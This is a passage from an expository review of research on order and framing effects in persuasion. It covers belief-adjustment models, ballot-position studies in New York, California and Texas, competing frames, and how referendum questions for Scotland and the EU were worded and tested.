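If this holds for two-sided texts in general, a question between the sides should push readers towards whichever side comes last. The belief-adjustment model makes the same prediction if the question gets readers to judge step by step instead of once at the end. But Hogarth and Einhorn built the model for cases where people combine several pieces of information, so it doesn't explain why an early rating had a similar effect when people judged the second item on its own. It doesn't cover the order of questions in opinion polls either. Burns and colleagues describe a Gallup poll in which people judged Bill Clinton and Al Gore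 separately. About 50% said Clinton was honest when they were asked about him first, compared with 57% when they had already answered the same question about Gore.

Burns and colleagues prefer models that borrow the probability rules of quantum mechanics. In these models, answering one question changes the state of mind a person brings to the next. Researchers had used them to predict the effect of an early rating before observing it. Trueblood and Busemeyer found that a quantum model fitted data from medical and jury decisions better than the belief-adjustment model.

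### Negative information that persists

Burns and colleagues reanalysed three earlier studies and ran two new experiments. They found that negative items had a stronger effect on the positive items that followed them than positive items had on the negative items that followed them. Neither kind of model predicted this difference.

The usual comparison of two orders can't reveal this, because it gives only the total difference between them. Burns and colleagues also needed to know how people rated each item when they saw it alone. Suppose people rate a policy 70 out of 100 after reading only an argument for it, but 60 if they read an argument against it first. They rate the policy 30 after reading only the argument against it, but 34 if they read the argument for it first. The argument against the policy has then shifted the next judgment by 10 points, and the argument for it by 4.

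The belief-adjustment model can predict a pattern like this only if the reader's initial opinion is further from the negative material than from the positive. For a reader who starts out sceptical, it predicts that positive arguments will have more effect because they have more room to shift the reader's opinion. Burns and colleagues found that negative items carried over more strongly across various tasks and materials, which suggests that something other than distance is involved. This effect was also separate from that of giving an early rating.

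The critical side of a two-sided text may not always have an advantage. Burns and colleagues deliberately used material that had little to do with the participants. They mention other studies in which people paid less attention to bad news, especially when it was about themselves, such as evidence that they were less attractive than they thought. Someone who takes homeopathic remedies every winter might discount the scientific consensus because it is fairly personal bad news for her.

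### When the last study wins

Scientists face a similar problem when a new study contradicts an old one. The statistician Andrew Gelman suspected that researchers give too much weight to whichever study came first, and so keep believing a small study with an exciting result even after a much larger one finds nothing. His "time-reversal heuristic" is to imagine that the studies had appeared in the opposite order and ask whether you would draw the same conclusion.

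Ernst, Hoekstra and colleagues, including Gelman, tested his suspicion in *Do Researchers Anchor their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* (2018). They wrote to psychologists who had recently published in six journals and recruited first-year psychology students. Participants read about two studies of a treatment for panic attacks, one with 40 patients that found a large benefit and one with 200 that found no evidence of benefit. Half saw the small study first, and the rest saw the large one first. They rated their belief in the treatment after the first study and again after both.

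The researchers had preregistered a prediction of primacy, but both the academics and the students gave more weight to the study they saw last.

Since participants gave a rating after each study, the belief-adjustment model predicts this result. Ernst and colleagues attribute the recency effect to the large study, which lowered people's belief more when it followed the promising small study than when it came first. The model predicts this difference too, because belief is higher after the small study. But it also implies that the small study should have raised belief more when it came second, which Ernst and colleagues don't give as a cause.

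Another explanation is that readers interpret a failed replication differently from an initial failure. When a second laboratory repeats a study with five times as many patients and finds nothing, readers may take that as evidence against the earlier finding. When the large study comes first, there is no earlier finding to overturn. If this explanation is right, the result is a poor guide to how people read two arguments about assisted dying, because neither argument is a repeat of the other.

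### When both sides come in one message

An ordinary article usually presents both sides without a break. Norman, Blessing and Myrick (2025), in *Two-sided messages in GM food news*, gave people an online article about genetically modified (GM) food that presented either the risks or the benefits first. A third group read an article on another topic. The order had no significant effect on people's overall attitudes to GM food or on their positive emotions.

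People who read about the risks first were angrier than those who read the unrelated article. This doesn't show that the order caused the anger, because the people who read the unrelated article read nothing about modified food. To show that, the researchers would need to find a difference between the two groups that read about both risks and benefits.

The lack of an effect on attitudes fits the third homeopathy experiment and the results from people in Qiao and Lagnado's study who judged the evidence in larger blocks. It also fits the null result among law students, who could turn back to earlier pages.

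A related question is when a persuasive message should acknowledge what its readers already believe. *When people hold morally-based attitudes* (Young, 2021) describes research suggesting that two-sided messages can encourage people with strong moral convictions to consider opposing views. In a 2024 paper, the psychologists Xu and Petty considered messages that acknowledge the reader's own side at the end. This work is relevant to the homeopathy experiments because supporters of homeopathy also read something that agreed with them alongside something that did not. But a reader might become more willing to listen to opponents of assisted dying and still support it as firmly as before, so we can't tell from greater openness which side was more persuasive.

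### Replying after one side

In a conversation, people often respond to one side before they have heard the other. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the case for assisted dying, replies that it sounds convincing, and only then asks what opponents say. If the belief-adjustment model is right, the opponents' arguments can shift her view further because she has already judged the first side, and she may end up closer to the opponents than if she had read both sides in one answer.

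This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested a conversation. The evidence for it is also weaker than it appears from the model. Qiao and Lagnado found recency when people responded to every piece of evidence, but not when they gave their judgment only after each side, which is roughly what our reader did. The risk may therefore be greater in a long exchange where she comments on one argument at a time.

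Her reply also differs from a questionnaire rating because she chose to give it, in her own words, to something that answered her. That might make her more attached to her first opinion than a participant who has to click on a number to continue. If so, her reply would help the side she heard first, and the belief-adjustment model's prediction would have the wrong sign.

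## Candidate order on ballots

Some elections randomize or rotate the order of candidates' names on the ballot. The same candidate then appears first for some voters and lower down for others, so researchers can see how her vote changes with her place on the ballot. These elections provide the best field evidence on order effects because the voters are making a real choice and far outnumber the people any laboratory could recruit.

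Most elections are no use for measuring how candidate order affects votes. Some places list incumbents first, or candidates from the party that won the last race for governor, according to an overview by the MIT Election Lab. If those candidates win, they may simply have been more popular. Alphabetical order has a similar problem, since candidates with certain surnames may attract more votes wherever they appear on the ballot.

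### The 1998 primary in New York City

Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, studied the 1998 Democratic primary in New York City, which had 79 contested positions. The city rotated the order of names between precincts, so each candidate came first in nearly the same number of precincts. Precincts had only about 80 voters each, so it is unlikely that one version of the ballot went mainly to one kind of neighbourhood.

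Koppell and Steen counted votes by ballot position instead of by candidate. Every candidate occupied each position equally often, so if order made no difference, each position in a race with n candidates would receive 1/n of the votes. In the four-way race for governor, the first position received 27.3% instead of 25%. It received more than an equal share in 71 of the 79 contests. Its advantage was about 2 percentage points for the statewide offices, and the median advantage in the 75 local contests was 3.6 points.

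Results for single local contests were noisy, ranging from a loss of 10.6 points to a gain of 11.4. The first position received more than an equal share of the votes in 67 of the 75 contests, but the difference was statistically significant in only 17. When Koppell and Steen pooled the local contests, the first position had 47.9% of the votes instead of the expected 45.4%, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

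An advantage over an equal share is smaller than the gain from moving to first place. Suppose two candidates each get 53.6% where they come first and 46.4% where they come second. The first position then beats its equal share by 3.6 points, but moving from second place to first gains each candidate 7.2 points. In general:

gain from first place = advantage over an equal share × n / (n − 1)

For governor, this gives 2.3 × 4/3, or about 3 points. If order affected only people who automatically pick the first name, they would have made up about 3% of voters in that race and about 7% in a two-candidate local contest with the median advantage.

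In seven contests, the advantage of being listed first was larger than the winner's margin. One was a congressional primary that Anthony Weiner won by fewer than 500 of about 45,000 votes. He beat Melinda Katz by 3,729 votes to 3,110 where his name was listed first, but lost to her by 3,575 to 3,282 where hers was. Koppell and Steen think Katz would probably have won if her name had been first on every ballot.

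They also disclose that the project began as research for a lawsuit challenging how New York State awarded the top ballot position. The plaintiff was one author's father and the other's father-in-law. Independent confirmation would therefore be useful, although an author's preferences can have little effect on a count of votes by position.

### Primaries and general elections in California

California draws the letters of the alphabet at random before each election to set the order of candidates. For statewide offices, it then rotates the names through its 80 Assembly districts. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, analysed 80 of these statewide races between 1978 and 2002, with 473 candidates.

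In the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush did about 9.5 points better in Californian districts where he was listed first on the ballot than in those where he was listed last. Krosnick, Miller and Tichy attributed this gap to ballot order. Ho and Imai later found that the districts where Bush was listed first happened to have more registered Republicans, which the ballot can't have caused because voters had registered before the election. When they compared first place with all other positions rather than just last place, Bush's gain fell to about 1 point and could easily have been chance. The MIT Election Lab's overview still gives the larger figure and omits this objection.

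Because California makes only one draw per election, a coincidence like this can mislead researchers no matter how many people vote. Ho and Imai combined many elections so that such coincidences would tend to average out. This table gives the average gain from being listed first rather than elsewhere, in percentage points, with the margin of error.

| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
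| Democrats | 0.1 ± 0.9 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
| Republicans | −0.1 ± 1.0 | 2.2 ± 0.9 |
| Libertarians | 0.23 ± 0.04 | 6.6 ± 2.8 |
| Candidates without a party | 2.0 ± 0.6 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |

Party labels are a likely reason for the contrast. In a general election, voters learn much of what they want to know from the word "Democrat" or "Republican" beside a candidate's name. In a primary, all the candidates share the same label, so it doesn't help voters choose. The results for candidates without a party fit this explanation, but the only nonpartisan office in the data was Superintendent of Education, so Ho and Imai couldn't tell whether order mattered there because there were no party labels or because few voters follow that race.

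The average effects for Democrats and Republicans in general elections are near zero, so an effect much above 1 point is unlikely, at least in California. Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen, whose work the MIT Election Lab summarises, studied the state's 1998 general election and found that some candidates lost votes when listed first, and that being listed last helped about as often as being listed first. We would expect roughly this pattern if most of the differences were due to chance.

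### Who wins local office

We can't tell from vote shares how often ballot order changes who wins. *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (Meredith and Salant, 2012) cites an Australian study by King and Leigh in which the estimated benefit of being listed first was larger than the winning margin in 40 of 595 races. The winner was listed first in only five of those 40.

Meredith and Salant counted winners in 7,846 elections to Californian city councils, school boards and community college boards from 1995 to 2008. Local ballots in California list candidates by a randomly ordered alphabet but don't rotate the order, so each candidate has only one position in a race. Because the order is random, candidates listed first should be no better on average than the rest, and if position had no effect, they should win no more often.

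First-listed candidates won 55.1% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if order made no difference. The expected rate is that high because many of these elections filled several seats. Being listed first therefore turned about one in ten losses into wins (4.8 out of 49.7). Meredith and Salant also checked whether the draw for ballot order was random by counting incumbents, who made up 35.0% of first-listed candidates. The expected share was 34.2%, and the difference is well within chance.

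*Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) extended the period to 2021 and included more kinds of local office, for a total of 29,076 elections. First-listed candidates received 33% of the vote on average and the others 22.9%, but most of this gap comes from differences in the number of candidates per race, not from voters' reactions to the order. Half the candidates in a two-person race are listed first, compared with one in eight in an eight-person race, so first-listed candidates are more likely to come from small fields, where the average share is larger.

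Freeder and colleagues found that, after accounting for the number of candidates, being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share and 4.7 to 5.8 points to her probability of winning. The second figure is larger because a small shift in votes can change the result of a close race. The estimated effect on winning is similar to Meredith and Salant's, but it doesn't independently confirm theirs, since both teams used the same archive and many of the same elections.

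Among candidates who were not incumbents, being listed first added 1.9 points to the vote share of non-white candidates and 1.2 points to that of white candidates, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). Women gained 1.5 points and men 1.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Freeder and colleagues inferred race from candidates' names using software, which must have misclassified some candidates. Random errors of this kind would usually make a real difference look smaller.

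The racial difference was largest in the least Democratic counties, where non-white candidates gained about 3 points and white candidates about 1. It almost disappeared in the most Democratic counties. Freeder and colleagues suggest that a prominent position may help non-white candidates overcome stereotypes among Republican voters. Alternatively, these candidates may already have so much support in Democratic areas that they have little left to gain. County-level results can't separate these explanations, and Freeder and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory.

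### Why the first name gains

The most common explanation is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for choosing the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A voter who satisfices reads down the ballot and votes for the first acceptable candidate. Ho and Imai propose a version in which a voter stops once the effort of considering another name outweighs the expected gain. If voters satisfice, first place should matter more when there are more candidates and when voters have less information. The Californian data fit both predictions fairly well.

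Meredith and Salant found a harder test of satisficing in elections that fill several seats. Satisficing predicts that the first two candidates will do equally well, because a voter with two or more votes can't run out of them before reaching the second name. But among races with at least two winners and two losers, the first candidate won 52.3% of the time, the second 45.4% and the third 43.9%.

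Perhaps some voters don't realise that they have more than one vote. Meredith and Salant looked at a sample of ballots from one school board election with three seats, and about two-thirds of the people who voted in that race used all three votes. They also worked out what would happen if everyone used only one. Let F be the probability that a candidate falls below a voter's standard. If we set aside voters who find nobody acceptable, who would add equally to every position, the shares of the vote are:

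first name: 1 − F

second name: F × (1 − F)

third name: F² × (1 − F)

Under simple satisficing, the gap between the first two names is (1 − F)², and the gap between the second and third is F times as large. Meredith and Salant applied this to the rates of winning. The first gap was 6.9 points, which implies that F is about 0.74, so the second gap should have been about 5 points. It was 1.4 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Simple satisficing therefore can't fully explain the results, even if every voter misunderstood the ballot.

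Voters might also treat being listed first as an implied endorsement. If that were the whole explanation, the advantage would disappear when voters knew the order was random. California publicises its random draw, yet the first name still gains there, so implied endorsement is unlikely to explain the whole effect. It could still explain part of it, because many voters have probably never heard of the draw.

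The effect of implied endorsement is best tested where ballot order reflects past success. According to the MIT Election Lab, Darren Grant studied nearly five decades of elections in Wyoming and found that "prevailing party" laws raised the favoured candidate's share by 2 points or more. This is larger than the effect on major parties in California's general elections, as we would expect if voters took being listed first as an endorsement. But the two states differ in many other ways, and a Wyoming voter could favour the first name without knowing why it was there.

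Freeder and colleagues prefer to explain the effect by salience, meaning that voters notice the first name more. They expected the candidates voters would otherwise overlook to benefit most. The larger gain for non-white candidates fits this explanation, and so does the lack of a clear racial difference among incumbents, whom voters already know. The similar gains for men and women do not fit, because Freeder and colleagues had expected women to benefit more.

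Some of Meredith and Salant's results also fit poorly with this version of salience. Being listed first raised incumbents' chances of winning by 2 points more than it raised other candidates' chances, although incumbents need the attention least. Being first also gained stronger candidates more votes than weaker ones, particularly in crowded races. Perhaps voters have to both notice a candidate and find her acceptable, in which case extra attention would do little for a weak one. That explanation would combine salience with satisficing, but nobody has tested it against these data.

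In the elections Meredith and Salant studied, candidates in the middle of the list did worst, not those at the end. Attention helps explain this pattern, which satisficing does not. Readers often give more weight to the beginning and end of a sequence, so the middle names may have received the least thought.

### Why propositions differ from candidates

In 2012, allies of California's governor, Jerry Brown, persuaded the legislature to change the elections code so that his tax initiative would come first among 11 propositions. Many people assumed they wanted to improve its chances. Past results seemed to support the idea that an earlier place helps, because the share voting yes in California fell by about half a percentage point with each place down the ballot.

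But the old code put the legislature's proposals ahead of those from citizens, and between 1958 and 2014 voters approved 72% of the legislature's proposals and 37% of the citizens'. Better evidence comes from Texas, which has drawn the order of its propositions by lot since 1986. Across the 240 propositions Texans voted on up to 2015, position and approval had almost no correlation (−0.01).

California doesn't randomize the order of its propositions, but we can compare the final votes on 242 of them with earlier opinion polls. Most of the polls left out some propositions and over a third asked about them in a different order, so they didn't simply reproduce the ballot. Each place further down the ballot was associated with a loss of 0.07 points relative to the poll, which could easily be chance. The plausible range runs from a loss of 0.31 points per place to a gain of 0.17, so there could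 still be a modest effect of up to about 3 points for a proposition ten places lower.

Order may matter less for propositions in California because voters know more about them, since the polls there covered mainly prominent issues. That can't explain Texas, where most propositions were technical amendments to the state constitution and usually appeared in years without major candidate races. If a lack of information were enough to produce an order effect, Texas should have had one.

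The structure of the choice is a better explanation. Candidates for one office compete for the same vote, so when a voter settles on the first acceptable name, everyone listed below it loses a possible vote. Propositions don't compete this way, since people answer yes or no to each one separately. A voter who gives up halfway down the ballot leaves the later propositions blank, which lowers the number of votes on them but need not change the share voting yes.

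Salience leads to the same prediction if a prominent proposition attracts the attention of opponents as well as supporters. Fatigue could still produce an effect if tired voters preferred to leave the law as it was. They should then vote "no" more often near the bottom of the ballot, but neither state's results clearly show that. Support for propositions was about 0.3 to 0.4 points lower for each additional proposition on the ballot. But ballot length wasn't random, so longer ballots may have included weaker proposals.

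The null result for propositions also has limited relevance to two-sided texts. The comparisons in Texas and California tested the effect of a proposition's position on the ballot, which is like the order of topics in a newspaper. They did not test the effect of swapping the "yes" and "no" boxes within a question, which would be the equivalent of putting the case for assisted dying before the case against it.

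### From a list of names to two arguments

A list of candidates is closer to a two-sided text, because the candidates compete for the reader's support. The closest match is a race with two candidates for one seat. Meredith and Salant studied 1,717 such races and found that being listed first instead of second raised a candidate's vote share by about 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

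The analogy between ballots and two-sided arguments is limited because a ballot lists candidates without arguments. A voter who has never heard of either school board candidate has almost nothing to guide her except their names, occupations and order. Someone reading two paragraphs on assisted dying has reasons to consider and probably already had a view.

Candidate order generally matters most where voters know least, so we should expect order to matter less in a text that informs its readers. The strongest evidence for this is the contrast between California's primaries and its general elections. In New York, too, the advantage of being listed first was about 2 points for statewide offices and almost 4 for local party posts. The prominence of the office is a less reliable guide to the size of the effect in California, where Ho and Imai found no consistent pattern across statewide offices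 apart from the nonpartisan one.

The direction of the effect may not carry over either. Being listed first helps candidates on ballots, but the last argument won in most of the mock trials. Koppell and Steen adopt a theory from Krosnick and his colleagues that would explain part of this difference. According to the theory, people who can see all the options find the first easiest to choose, while people who hear the options read aloud remember the last most clearly. Readers can see a two-sided text on the page, as they can a ballot, but they take in its arguments one after another, as jurors do.

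Satisficing would also mean that the ballot effect arises largely because voters who stop at the first acceptable name never consider the others. Election returns can't confirm this because they record votes, not which names people read. If this explanation is right, the ballot results are a better guide to readers who stop after the first paragraph than to those who finish both sides.

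## Competing frames and the wording of referendum questions

Somebody has to choose the wording of a policy question on a ballot, whereas a candidate's name is already fixed. The best-known evidence that this choice matters comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. They described the programmes' results to 152 students in terms of lives saved, and to another 155 in terms of deaths.

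| | Certain outcome | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved" wording | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be (28%) |
| "Die" wording | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will (78%) |

If 600 people would otherwise die, saving 200 means that 400 die, so the two rows describe the same programmes. Yet the share choosing the certain outcome fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed. This is equivalency framing, as when a doctor chooses between giving a survival rate and a mortality rate.

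In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each extra life matters less as the number grows. The starting point is everyone's death under the "saved" wording and everyone's survival under the "die" wording. If, for illustration, the value of a gain or loss is the square root of the number of lives, saving 200 people for certain is worth about 14.1 and a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth only 8.2, so people prefer certainty. For losses, 400 certain deaths feel like −20 and a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths feels like −16.3, so people prefer to gamble.

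The effect has replicated, but it is smaller than it first appeared. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment in 36 samples with over 6,000 people and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers on framing and risky decisions gave an average of 0.31. When Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalysed that literature with a method meant to correct for unpublished null results, their estimate rose to 0.52. Both averages cover many kinds of task, and the effect varied a good deal from task to task.

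### Giving both descriptions of the same fact

Researchers still disagree about whether the disease problem reveals an error. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. If she also takes "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the certain programme really is better in the first wording than in the second. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that the effect disappeared when he specified that exactly 200 people would be saved or exactly 400 would die. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) also removed the ambiguity but still found a framing effect, so misreading is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

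A writer can avoid this ambiguity by giving both numbers. In a 1995 study, Kühberger told readers both how many people would live and how many would die under the programme with the certain outcome, and the framing effect disappeared.

Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, tested conditions closer to a political debate. He gave people problems of this kind in one wording, then gave some of them the opposite wording as well. Seeing both wordings greatly reduced the framing effect and sometimes eliminated it, as did discussion with people who had read the other wording.

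A writer can balance a numerical fact fairly simply by stating it both ways. Most political disagreements are harder to balance because the two sides stress different considerations.

### Opposing frames at the same time

Early experiments on emphasis framing usually gave each person only one side's frame. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, objected that in real politics each party tries to frame an issue in its own favour and voters hear from both.

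The survey experiments used two issues. On the first, people said whether the government should spend more on opportunities for the poor, and the question mentioned that this would help poor people get ahead, that it might mean higher taxes, or both. On the second, people said whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally, and the question mentioned free speech, the risk of violence, or both.

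Chong and Druckman report in their 2007 review *Framing Theory* that 85% of Sniderman and Theriault's respondents would allow the rally when the question stressed only free speech, compared with 45% when it stressed only the risk of violence. When people received both frames, their answers depended more on the values they already held. Those who cared most about liberty tended to allow the rally, and those who cared most about order tended to oppose it.

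This is a stronger claim than saying the two frames cancel out on average. In the table below, half the public values liberty most and the other half values order most. The split between the groups and the last column are invented, but the averages for the two single frames match the real ones.

| Share who would allow the rally | Free speech only | Risk of violence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
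| People who value liberty most | 95% | 65% | 90% |
| People who value order most | 75% | 25% | 40% |
| Everyone | 85% | 45% | 65% |

With both frames, overall support is halfway between the two extremes. But the groups are 50 points apart, which the bottom row doesn't show. This gap is wider than with either frame alone because each group has now read the consideration it cares about.

Sniderman and Theriault concluded that earlier research had exaggerated how easily politicians can manipulate the public. Their result suggests that readers of a text on assisted dying could each find the concern they care about most, whether personal choice or protecting vulnerable patients, and judge accordingly.

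### Strong and weak frames

In Sniderman and Theriault's experiments, both frames appealed to considerations that many people find important. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) asked what happens when one side's frame is better.

Chong and Druckman ran experiments on two issues, an extremist group's rally and a proposal to limit the growth of a city. In a pretest for the second, people rated how effective various frames were. Preserving open space was a strong frame in favour of the proposal, and its economic cost (for example, through higher house prices) was a strong frame against it. Weaker frames included the claims that compact development builds a sense of community and that the issue was too complicated for ordinary voters to decide. Other participants then read different combinations of these frames and gave their opinion of the proposal.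 The combinations varied in which side the frames supported, how strong they were and how often each side's frame appeared.

Strong frames on opposite sides largely cancelled out, as Sniderman and Theriault's results would suggest. When a strong frame faced a weak one, opinion moved toward the strong frame's side, even if people read the weak frame twice and the strong one only once. Sometimes the weak frame backfired, as if its weakness counted against its side.

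A text can therefore give each side the same number of arguments and words and still favour one of them. Adding more weak arguments won't restore the balance and may make it worse. Suppose the writer of our text on assisted dying pairs the claim that patients should control their own deaths with the claim that the law would create a lot of paperwork. Opponents get equal space, but the argument about patients who feel like a burden would have helped them more.

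"Strong" here means only that people in the pretest found a frame persuasive. Chong and Druckman warn that a strong frame isn't necessarily a better argument, since it may work by playing on fears or prejudices. A writer who balanced a text by matching the frames' persuasiveness might have to weaken a well-supported case or look for a more frightening example for the other side. Balancing the arguments by how good they are would be easier to defend, but readers might still lean one way.

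Supporters of the more reassuring view can reply that real campaigns are rarely as lopsided as the experimental conditions, because each side has a strong incentive to find its best frame, and weak frames are soon dropped in a contested election. This is a reasonable point about a long campaign with two well-funded sides. It applies much less to a short text by one author, who chooses the arguments for both sides.

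### How large the effects are when frames compete

Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited*, a meta-analysis of 138 experiments, is the best available summary of research on political framing. Overall, frames had a medium-sized effect on attitudes and emotions, but the effect was small in experiments where frames competed. Frames had almost no effect on behaviour.

This fits the view that competition weakens framing, but it can't settle whether competition removes it. An average over competitive experiments combines matched frames, which should cancel out, with unmatched frames, which should still have an effect. A small average could come from small effects everywhere or from a few large effects among many near zero. Chong and Druckman's results support the second possibility.

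Frames may also have less effect in real campaigns because voters already know which side their party is on. *Framing Effects* summarises a survey experiment by Bechtel and colleagues (2015) during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration policy. People who received frames or cues about the parties' positions moved towards the position of the party they already supported, whichever side the frame favoured. A frame against the proposal could therefore increase support for it among people whose party was in favour.

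Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) found something similar in the US. People who were told that the parties were not far apart on an issue tended to side with the stronger frame, while those told that the parties were polarised followed their own party, even if its frame was weaker.

In these results, voters followed their party rather than simply following whichever frame they received. Sniderman and Theriault believed they had found something different, that people follow their own values after considering both sides. The two would be hard to tell apart in many surveys, since people often choose a party that shares their values.

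### Frames received days or weeks apart

People who follow a campaign may hear one side's message long before the other's. Chong and Druckman studied this in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), with experiments on limits to city growth and on the Patriot Act, the US law that widened the government's surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks. Frames for the law stressed the threat of terrorism, and frames against it stressed civil liberties.

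Opposing messages cancelled each other out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Miller and Campbell found a similar result in 1959, when people favoured the side of a trial they heard last if a week separated the two sides.

Chong and Druckman found an exception among participants they had encouraged to evaluate each message as they read it, by saying how far it made them support or oppose the policy. These people formed lasting opinions and gave the earlier message more weight than the later one.

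The belief-adjustment model predicts recency when people judge step by step, as these participants did. The delay may explain the difference. In Qiao and Lagnado's experiment, the next piece of evidence followed within minutes, while people still remembered the earlier evidence. After two weeks, people who never formed an opinion remember little of the first message, but those who did can remember their opinion even if they have forgotten the reasons for it. This also fits Haugtvedt and Wegener's finding that careful readers favour the first message.

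### One question, several possible wordings

In all these experiments, researchers could add a second frame to balance the first. Whoever drafts a ballot question has less freedom, because the question has to be short and the same for every voter.

Polls on assisted dying show how much wording can matter. In 2013, Gallup found that 70% of Americans thought doctors should be allowed to end an incurable patient's life "by some painless means", but only 51% thought doctors should be allowed to "assist the patient to commit suicide". The questions also differed in substance. In the first, the doctor ended the patient's life at the request of the patient and the family, while in the second, the patient was in severe pain and the doctor only helped. Many people would find the second practice easier to accept, so the word "suicide" is the most likely reason it received less support.

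Some countries have an independent body check for this kind of problem before a vote. In the UK, the Electoral Commission assesses whether a proposed referendum question is clear, simple and unambiguous, and whether it misleads voters or encourages one answer over another.

The Commission's researchers show people the proposed question in interviews and focus groups. Participants try to answer it, explain what they think it means, say which words they find confusing or biased, and compare it with other versions. The Commission also asks plain-language experts and likely campaigners for their views.

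### The Scottish question

For the 2014 referendum on independence, the Scottish Government proposed the question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" Participants in the Electoral Commission's testing understood it, but many thought that "Do you agree" encouraged people to vote yes. In January 2013 the Commission recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", and the Scottish Government accepted the change.

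Survey research supports this worry. In an experiment by Schuman and Presser, about 60% of one group of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. In another group, about 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame. Since both groups were random samples of the same public, some people must have been willing to agree with either statement. Survey researchers call this tendency acquiescence.

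A poll that Lord Ashcroft published in 2012 suggests how much wording could affect support for independence in Scotland. When the question was whether people agreed that Scotland should be an independent country, 41% said yes. Adding "or disagree" lowered this to 39%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in an ordinary poll. Support was only 33% when the question was whether Scotland should become an independent country or remain part of the United Kingdom.

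The last question removed the invitation to agree, but it also named the alternative and described it as staying in something. A supporter of independence could object that "remain part of" makes the Union sound comfortable, while an opponent could object that a question which never mentions the United Kingdom leaves out what Scots would be giving up. Ashcroft's poll didn't include the wording that the Commission later recommended, so it can't be used to estimate how many votes the change affected.

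### The EU question

The question for the 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union went through more versions.

| Stage | Wording | Answers | Main problem found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member's bill in Parliament, 2013 | Do you think that the United Kingdom should be a member of the European Union? | Yes / No | Some people took it to mean that the UK was not yet a member |
| The government's bill, 2015 | Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union? | Yes / No | Some people thought it favoured staying |
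| The 2016 ballot | Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union or leave the European Union? | Remain a member of the European Union / Leave the European Union | |

The problem in 2013 was that a voter who wrongly believed the UK was outside the EU might have voted "no" to keep things as they were, and so voted to leave by mistake. The word "remain" solved this by making it clear that the UK was already a member.

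That solution led to the complaint about balance, because the government's version mentioned staying but not leaving and gave "yes" to the side that wanted no change. The Commission reported in 2015 that voters understood the question, but some campaigners and members of the public thought it was unbalanced. It recommended naming both options and dropping "yes" and "no", and Parliament adopted the new question.

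The Commission had allowed a yes/no question in Scotland, where "yes" was the answer for change. It did not require both options there too, partly because it responded to what participants in each test found unfair, and by 2013 the Scottish campaigns had already been calling themselves Yes Scotland and Better Together for months. The wording that people consider fair depends partly on the debate around it. When the Scottish Government wanted to reuse the 2014 question in a future referendum, the Commission argued in 2019 that it should test the question again.

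Even the revised EU question had to put one option first, and "remain" came before "leave" in both the question and the list of answers. Every voter saw the same order, so we can't tell from the result whether the order made any difference.

### Ballot measures in the United States

Officials who write a ballot question can word it to favour the result they want. In 1996, about 55% of California voters approved Proposition 209, which said that the state should not discriminate against people or give them preferential treatment because of their race or sex. Campaigners in Houston proposed similar language for a vote in 1997. The city council, which wanted to keep its affirmative action programme, instead asked voters whether to end the use of affirmative action for women and minorities, and about 55% voted no.

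Neither wording was simply false, since ending "preferential treatment" would have ended the programmes that the council called affirmative action. Houston and California had different voters and campaigns, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the wording.

In *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?*, Burnett and Kogan (2015) ran a survey experiment in which people read different descriptions of the same ballot measures. Some also received campaign information. The descriptions had a sizeable effect on people who received no other information, but endorsements from well-known interest groups greatly reduced this effect.

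This resembles the pattern for candidates in California, where ballot order mattered in primaries but hardly at all for the major parties in general elections. Voters can learn something useful from an endorsement, as they can from a party label, however the ballot presents the choice. So wording should matter most for obscure measures that nobody campaigns on. Voters had heard months of argument about Scottish independence and EU membership before they saw a ballot paper, so the final wording of those questions probably changed few votes.

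Campaigns can't always be relied on to offset the effect of the wording, though. People in a survey experiment read an endorsement just before they answer, whereas many real voters never learn who supports a measure. Campaigners may also adopt the ballot's language if it helps them.

### What question testing can establish

The Commission's method is good at finding misunderstandings. Researchers can learn from just a few interviews that some people think the UK is outside the EU. The method is also good at finding words that people on one side resent, which matters if the losers are to accept the result.

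Interviews and focus groups can't measure how many votes a wording would change, because they involve too few people and participants don't vote in randomly assigned groups.

People don't always notice the words that influence them. In an experiment by Donald Rugg, published in 1941, 54% of Americans said that the US should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, but 75% said that it should not "allow" them. Not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it, yet the answers differed by 21 points. Someone who read only one version might well have thought it was fair. Conversely, a phrase can annoy a focus group without changing anyone's vote.

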